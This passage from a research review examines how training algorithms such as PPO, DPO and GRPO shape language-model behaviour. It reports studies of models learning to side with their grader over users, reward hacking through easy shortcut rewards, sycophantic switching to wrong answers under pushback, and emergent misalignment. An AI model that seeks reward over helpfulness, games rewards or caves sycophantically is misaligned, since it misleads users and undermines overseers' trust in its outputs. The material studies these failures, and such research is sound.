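Geodesic stresses that toy models don't prove that language models will behave this way. Its results also depend on the softmax form of the policy. A real model may also act on a mixture of motives instead of choosing one for each answer.

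### Measuring reward-seeking in trained models

Motives that produce the same behavior in training are hard to tell apart. A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to help its users will usually give the same answers, because graders mostly reward helpful ones. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a way to separate the two. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes the method. The researchers fine-tune a model on synthetic documents, from which it learns that its grader favors one thing and some other authority, such as its users or the law, favors another. They then test which one the model follows. Repeating this with versions saved at different points in reinforcement learning shows how the model's choice changes during training.

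Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from one training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning selects for reward-seeking, although one run is not enough to establish how general the effect is.

vigji tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The two results need not conflict. The models had different starting points and training tasks, and in the *Physics of RL* model either kind of difference could determine whether reward-seeking spreads. A single failed replication does not identify which difference mattered, or whether the original effect was specific to o3.

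Both studies compare earlier and later versions of a model, so they concern the amount of training, not the choice of algorithm. To measure the algorithm's effect with the same method, researchers could train one starting model twice, with the same prompts and rewards but different update rules, and then teach both resulting models the same conflicting beliefs. They would also need to repeat each run with several seeds, since Geodesic's simulations suggest that chance alone could give two models trained with the same algorithm different motives.

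## Identical rewards, different algorithms: what direct comparisons show

One way to test the effect of the algorithm is to train the same model twice with the same prompts and rewards but different update rules. The comparison can mislead if one algorithm has better settings or changes the model more in the same number of steps.

### What a fair comparison needs

In a direct comparison of two algorithms, both runs have to start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts and reward. The reward is the hardest to hold fixed. PPO and GRPO can use the same answer checker, but DPO learns from pairs of answers, and PPO can use those pairs only through a reward model fitted to them. Experiments comparing PPO with DPO therefore usually hold the preference data fixed rather than the reward, and errors in the reward model affect only PPO.

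Tuning can affect results more than the choice of algorithm. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* reports 80-step runs on grade-school problems in which GRPO ended at 52.6% accuracy with a learning rate of 0.00001. At three times that rate, it reached 47.8% after 30 steps and then fell to 37.2%. Four variants of GRPO with different normalizations averaged between 49.7% and 53.7%. A variant with a badly chosen learning rate could therefore look far worse than the others for reasons unrelated to its update rule.

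Each configuration also needs several random seeds. If a measurement has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between seeds, the difference between two algorithms has a standard error of 2 points with two seeds per algorithm and 1 point with eight.

The results of a comparison also depend on when training stops. Suppose training gradually makes a model more sycophantic, and one algorithm reaches 60% accuracy after 100 steps while another needs 200. At step 100, the slower algorithm's model will probably look less sycophantic because it has changed less. Comparing the two models when each reaches 60% removes this effect. Comparing them at equal KL divergence from the starting model instead measures how much sycophancy each algorithm adds for a given amount of overall change.

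Matched stopping points are especially important for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that emergent misalignment appears after the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. If two algorithms are compared after the same number of steps, the one that learns the task sooner could therefore look more dangerous. Only 2 of the 12 open models they tested showed emergent misalignment consistently across seeds.

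Rankings can also reverse with the amount of training data, so a comparison at a single size can mislead. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that GRPO beat supervised fine-tuning on MATH by 70% to 61% with 500 training examples, but lost by 48% to 72% with 7,500.

### Stated values after PPO, DPO and SimPO

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, made one of the few direct comparisons of how algorithms change the positions a model takes. They first fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, or Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers. They then trained the models with PPO, DPO or SimPO on the same preference pairs. At intervals, the models answered 550 questions on 11 topics, five times each, and GPT-4o classified each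 answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning had a large and early effect. Training on WildChat made Llama-3-3B 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, within the first 9% of training steps. Training on Alpaca made it 15 points more likely to support immigration and hardly any more neutral. These changes match the training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, mostly because the chatbot had declined to take a position, while 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

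The researchers conclude that later training on standard preference data rarely realigns a model's values. In most pairs in this data, the preferred and rejected answers take similar positions and differ mainly in style, so they provide little signal for changing a stance. But on UltraFeedback, a widely used data set, support for climate action rose by 27 points with SimPO, 20 with PPO and 1 with DPO.

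To create a clearer signal, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In some runs they labeled the supporting answers as preferred, and in others the opposing ones. The table shows how many percentage points more common the preferred stance became in Llama-3-3B.

| Fine-tuning data and topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
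|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, immigration | Support | 0 | 53 | 15 |
| WildChat, immigration | Oppose | 8 | 46 | 2 |
| WildChat, abortion | Support | −1 | 84 | 43 |
| WildChat, abortion | Oppose | 1 | 90 | 0 |
| Alpaca, immigration | Support | 7 | 28 | 6 |
| Alpaca, immigration | Oppose | 37 | 26 | −2 |
| Alpaca, abortion | Support | 11 | 41 | 14 |
| Alpaca, abortion | Oppose | 35 | 68 | 7 |

When applied to a model fine-tuned on WildChat, the three algorithms gave very different results from the same pairs. DPO moved the model furthest, while PPO hardly moved it. But Bhatia and colleagues used the recommended settings for each method, and DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which may explain some of DPO's larger effect. They also varied PPO's KL weight, DPO's $\beta$ and SimPO's target margin, but that doesn't correct for the difference in learning rates.

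They attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, but the penalty cannot be the whole explanation. With the Alpaca models, PPO produced large shifts when the opposing answers were preferred, larger than DPO's on 8 of the 11 topics. With the WildChat models, DPO's shifts were larger on all 11.

A likely reason for the reversal is that PPO trains on the model's own answers. The WildChat model must have been neutral about abortion at least 86% of the time, because DPO later lowered the share of neutral answers by 86 points. PPO therefore had few opposing answers to reinforce, whereas DPO takes them from the data set, even if the model would almost never write them. If so, the algorithm matters a great deal, but how much depends on the starting model.

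The paper's Alpaca figures show identical changes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen-3-4B, so at least one set is probably a mistake. The contrast with WildChat holds whichever model the figures belong to.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found that supervised fine-tuning accounts for much of a model's behavior. The team fine-tuned pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and compared them with the production models, which had received further training, including reinforcement learning. Both versions scored similarly on alignment dilemmas, refusals, unsafe answers and a programming task that offered a chance to cheat. This suggests Google's later training changed these traits little. A different algorithm might have changed them more, and the team warns against extending the result to other model families.

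### Sycophancy and broad misalignment

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared more algorithms on a single trait. All runs started from a fine-tuned version of OLMo-3-7B and used the same set of preference pairs. Some used DPO or one of six related methods that also contrast preferred answers with rejected ones, and another used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone.

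Each model then answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, chosen so that every model got them right. After each correct answer, a simulated user objected, for example by asking whether the model was sure. The researchers measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

| Training | Switched to a wrong answer | No readable answer after the objection | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
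| None (starting model) | 12.5% | 1.8% | 56.3% |
| Supervised, preferred answers only | 21.3% | 0% | 58.0% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 6.1% | 57.5% |
| APO-Zero | 32.4% | 10.7% | 57.8% |
| KTO | 33.6% | 13.9% | 58.2% |
| SimPO | 39.2% | 7.4% | 57.5% |
| IPO | 42.4% | 27.2% | 57.1% |
| ORPO | 44.1% | 0.1% | 56.3% |
| APO-Down | 44.5% | 48.9% | 52.4% |

Most of the models had nearly the same accuracy on MMLU, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the differences in sycophancy. Learning from rejected answers appears to increase sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use them, raised the sycophancy rate less than half as much as DPO did, even with a learning rate five times as high. Differences among the other methods are harder to interpret, because ORPO's learning rate was eight times DPO's and the APO-Down and IPO models often gave no readable answer.

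Changing the data had an even larger effect than changing the algorithm. In about half of the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the preferred answer and a small one the rejected answer. The large model gave way to objections 13.6% of the time and the small one 0.6%. DPO on these pairs alone raised the trained model's rate to 35% or 38% (the paper gives both figures). Swapping the labels lowered it to 0.6%, although the model also became worse at answering in the required format. The researchers found no overt examples of giving way to mistaken objections in the data, so this is another case of a trait spreading without being explicit in the training signal.

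How much the algorithms differ also depends on the test. When the user named a particular wrong answer, the starting model deferred to the user 97.5% of the time, and the rate stayed above 90% after training with every method in the table.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) held the algorithm fixed and changed the reward across 40 GRPO runs, each of which emphasized or suppressed a particular value. Average sycophancy ended higher than in a neutral run in 19 of the 20 runs that emphasized a value, and lower in all 20 that suppressed one. Most of the individual differences were within the margin of error, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be chance.

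Few studies have made this kind of comparison for broad misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models on 13 data sets but used a single fine-tuning procedure, so that differences would reflect the models and data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can cause broad misalignment. When reinforcement learning rewarded wrong answers, models without safety training became more misaligned than safety-trained ones, a pattern the researchers had not seen after supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that the starting model matters more in on-policy training, which fits the PPO results in *Value Drifts*. However, supervised fine-tuning shows the model complete bad answers, while reinforcement learning only scores the answers it writes, so the two methods also gave the models different information.

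The GlobalOpinionQA experiment, in which two update rules had the same reward, is still among the cleanest comparisons for expressed opinions.

### An easy reward added to a hard one

Some failures occur with every algorithm because they follow from the reward. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a developer adds an easy-to-earn reward to a hard one. In their toy example, each reward is worth 1. A shortcut always earns the easy reward and earns the hard one 10% of the time. An honest attempt earns the easy reward 10% of the time and the hard one 91% of the time. The shortcut therefore earns 1.10 on average, and the honest attempt earns 1.01.

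The policy starts with 45% honest attempts, 5% shortcuts and 50% answers that earn nothing. Under GRPO, Dr. GRPO and the exact policy gradient, honest attempts become more common at first, but then the shortcut takes over. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update leads to the shortcut from any starting mixture. The exact gradient leads to the shortcut because it has the higher average reward.

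As in Geodesic's toy models, the algorithm still affects how quickly the shortcut spreads. Once the useless answers have disappeared, a policy with 90% honest attempts and 10% shortcuts takes about 74 units of time to reach an even split under the ordinary gradient and about 24 under the natural gradient.

The researchers also trained language models with a reward for correctness plus one of four rewards that were easier to earn. In mathematics, the easier reward was for either an answer under 200 tokens or a negative final answer. In programming, it was for a program that ran in under 60 milliseconds or for one that ran in under 3 milliseconds, a limit no correct program could meet. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved within four attempts.

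| Reward and algorithm | Mathematics, short | Mathematics, negative | Programs, under 60 ms | Programs, under 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.6% | 7.6% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Correctness only, GRPO | 63.4% | 63.4% | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Sum of both, GRPO | 22.0% | 4.1% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Sum of both, Dr. GRPO | 21.2% | 3.9% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| Sum of both, each normalized separately | 21.7% | 2.1% | 37.2% | 12.3% |
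| Easy reward counts only if correct, GRPO | 58.1% | 63.2% | 59.5% | 58.5% |

With the summed reward, the three algorithms are within about five points of each other in every column. Keeping GRPO but changing how the rewards combine adds about 25 to 59 points. In the mathematics runs with the brevity reward, all three algorithms cut the average answer to nine tokens, only long enough for a guess in the required format. The reward clearly accounts for most of this failure.

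However, these runs weighted the two rewards equally, so they did not test unequal weights, where the algorithms should behave differently. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and a negative answer 0.1. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's division cancels the small weight, as with the length rewards discussed earlier. If half of those answers are negative, the negative ones get an advantage of 1 with the division and 0.05 without it. In a group where half the answers are correct and none are negative, the correct ones get an advantage of 1 with the division and 0.45 without it. Dropping the division therefore preserves the developer's 9-to-1 weighting across these groups.

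With those weights and GRPO, Qwen3-4B solved 61.6% of the problems, but Qwen3-1.7B solved only 4.0% and gave negative answers almost every time. Li and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's division, which they say makes small weights unsafe on hard prompts. They did not report results for Dr. GRPO with the same weights, which would have tested that explanation directly.

### Preferred answers that lose probability

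DPO can lower the probability of the answers it is meant to encourage. Its loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Only the difference between the two terms affects the loss, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose each starts at 10%. If the preferred answer drops to 5% and the rejected one to 0.1%, the loss with $\beta=0.1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.52. The policy has moved 14.9 percentage points of probability to other answers, and the loss does not depend on which ones.

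This can happen only when answers share weights. If each answer had its own separate score, a DPO step would raise the preferred answer's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose a model can reply "Yes", "No" or "Never", and represents each word by two numbers, one for its meaning and one for some other feature. "Yes" is (1, 1), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−1, −1). A word's score is the inner product of its numbers with an internal state that training can change.

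If the preferred response is "No" and the rejected one is "Never", DPO moves the state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", which is (0, 1). A step of size 1 in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers the score of "Never" by 1 and raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

| Reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No | 40% | 36.7% |
| Never | 40% | 13.5% |
| Yes | 20% | 49.8% |

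Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). In one experiment, DPO training intended to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. They trace the effect to training pairs whose two answers have similar internal representations, and removing those pairs greatly reduced the damage.

An exact policy gradient with a reward of 1 for "No" and 0 for the other replies would avoid the problem. A small step would raise the probability of "No", lower that of "Yes" and at first leave "Never" unchanged. This suggests that the algorithm is the cause. But the preference pair contains no judgment of "Yes", so PPO would need a reward model to score that reply. If the reward model wrongly scored "Yes" above "No", PPO would reach the same bad result. PPO still has an advantage because it samples "Yes" and can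 correct it if the reward model scores it properly.

### Capability and the compute ceiling

Swapping algorithms often changes accuracy less than it changes sycophancy or stated opinions. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* describes the differences between its GRPO variants as within seed noise. That is slightly too strong, because the variants' averages differed by up to 4 points, while two seeds of the same variant differed by at most 1.8. Still, two seeds are too few to rank the variants.

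The methods differed more when the program made 32 successive updates from each batch. Final accuracies on the two seeds were 53.8% and 52.1% with GRPO's clipping, and 52.3% and 53.1% with GSPO. They were 48.1% and 49.1% when the program ignored that the answers came from an older policy, and 48.0% and 46.3% with probability ratios but no clipping. A result that holds for one update per batch may therefore not hold for many.

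The prompt mattered far more than any of these choices. The untrained model solved 18.3% of the test problems with three worked examples in the prompt and 0.08% without them. At 0.08%, about 99.4% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one, so nearly all groups produce no update under any of the GRPO variants.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, looked for similarities in the weights. They subtracted the starting weights from the trained ones, split each resulting matrix into rank-1 components, and kept only the largest. Rescaling this component and adding it back to the starting model recovered an average of about 99% of the trained model's reasoning performance. This held for PPO, RLOO, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO, but not for supervised fine-tuning or distillation, which also changed the weights much more.

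This suggests that the five algorithms learn in a similar way, but they may still learn different things, because two changes can each be dominated by one component and point in different directions. The test also covered only reasoning benchmarks, so the components that Cai and colleagues discarded might affect tone, confidence or sycophancy even if they contribute little to mathematics.

Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). For every algorithm, the trained model's accuracy on one attempt was more than 40 percentage points below the starting model's accuracy with 256 attempts. The algorithms fell short by similar amounts, but the trained models may have solved different problems or used different methods.

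Most of these experiments are short, and short runs can't separate an algorithm that learns faster from one that ends up better. Khatri and colleagues addressed this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study that used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They fitted each recipe's performance $R$ after an amount of compute $C$ to an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

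Here $R_0$ is the starting performance and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to get halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

A hypothetical pair of recipes shows why the ceiling needs a separate estimate. Both start at 20% with $B=1$. The first has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway from its starting point to that ceiling after 1,000 hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% and takes 3,000 hours to get halfway. After 1,000 hours the first leads by 35% to 30%. They are level at 5,000 hours, and by 10,000 the second leads by about 51% to 47%.

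Khatri and colleagues found that how the loss averages over tokens, how advantages are normalized and the order of the training problems mainly affect how fast the model improves. The type of loss can also affect the ceiling on the model's performance, and CISPO and GSPO had higher ceilings than DAPO. Numerical precision in the model's last layer can affect the ceiling too, and it affects the mismatch between the sampling and training programs.

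This is the best evidence that some algorithmic choices have lasting effects on capability. It also fits Ge and colleagues' finding that dividing by the standard deviation helped less as training continued. But the curves only show the share of problems solved. Two normalizations with the same ceiling could still favor different solution methods or produce different side effects, which a developer would need to measure separately.

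### Adam and SGD

Developers can also change the algorithm's parameter optimizer while keeping the reward the same, which changes how updates are distributed across the network's weights. If one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another has a steady gradient of 0.001, SGD moves the first a thousand times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about the same amount.

*Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that SGD is surprisingly strong in reinforcement learning for language models and that its updates are sparse, meaning they change few weights. That might better preserve unrelated abilities, which survived better with Shampoo in the digit experiments by Pascanu and colleagues. But the number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much behavior changes, since a small change to an important weight can matter more than many changes to unimportant ones. Finding out how the optimizer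 affects behavior would require training models with each optimizer to the same accuracy, then giving them the same tests of forgetting, sycophancy and refusals.

Such a comparison would also have to tune the learning rates separately. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* points out that multiplying every gradient by a constant leaves Adam's step unchanged but multiplies SGD's step by the same constant. A normalization that only rescales the gradient could therefore seem to have no effect with Adam and a large effect with SGD, even though adjusting SGD's learning rate would cancel that effect.

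In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behavior on unrelated questions than the other. The differences they found were small and shrank as they tested more answers. In this experiment, how well the model had learned the bad advice predicted its misalignment better than the schedule did. They varied only the learning-rate schedule, so switching from Adam to SGD could still have a larger effect.
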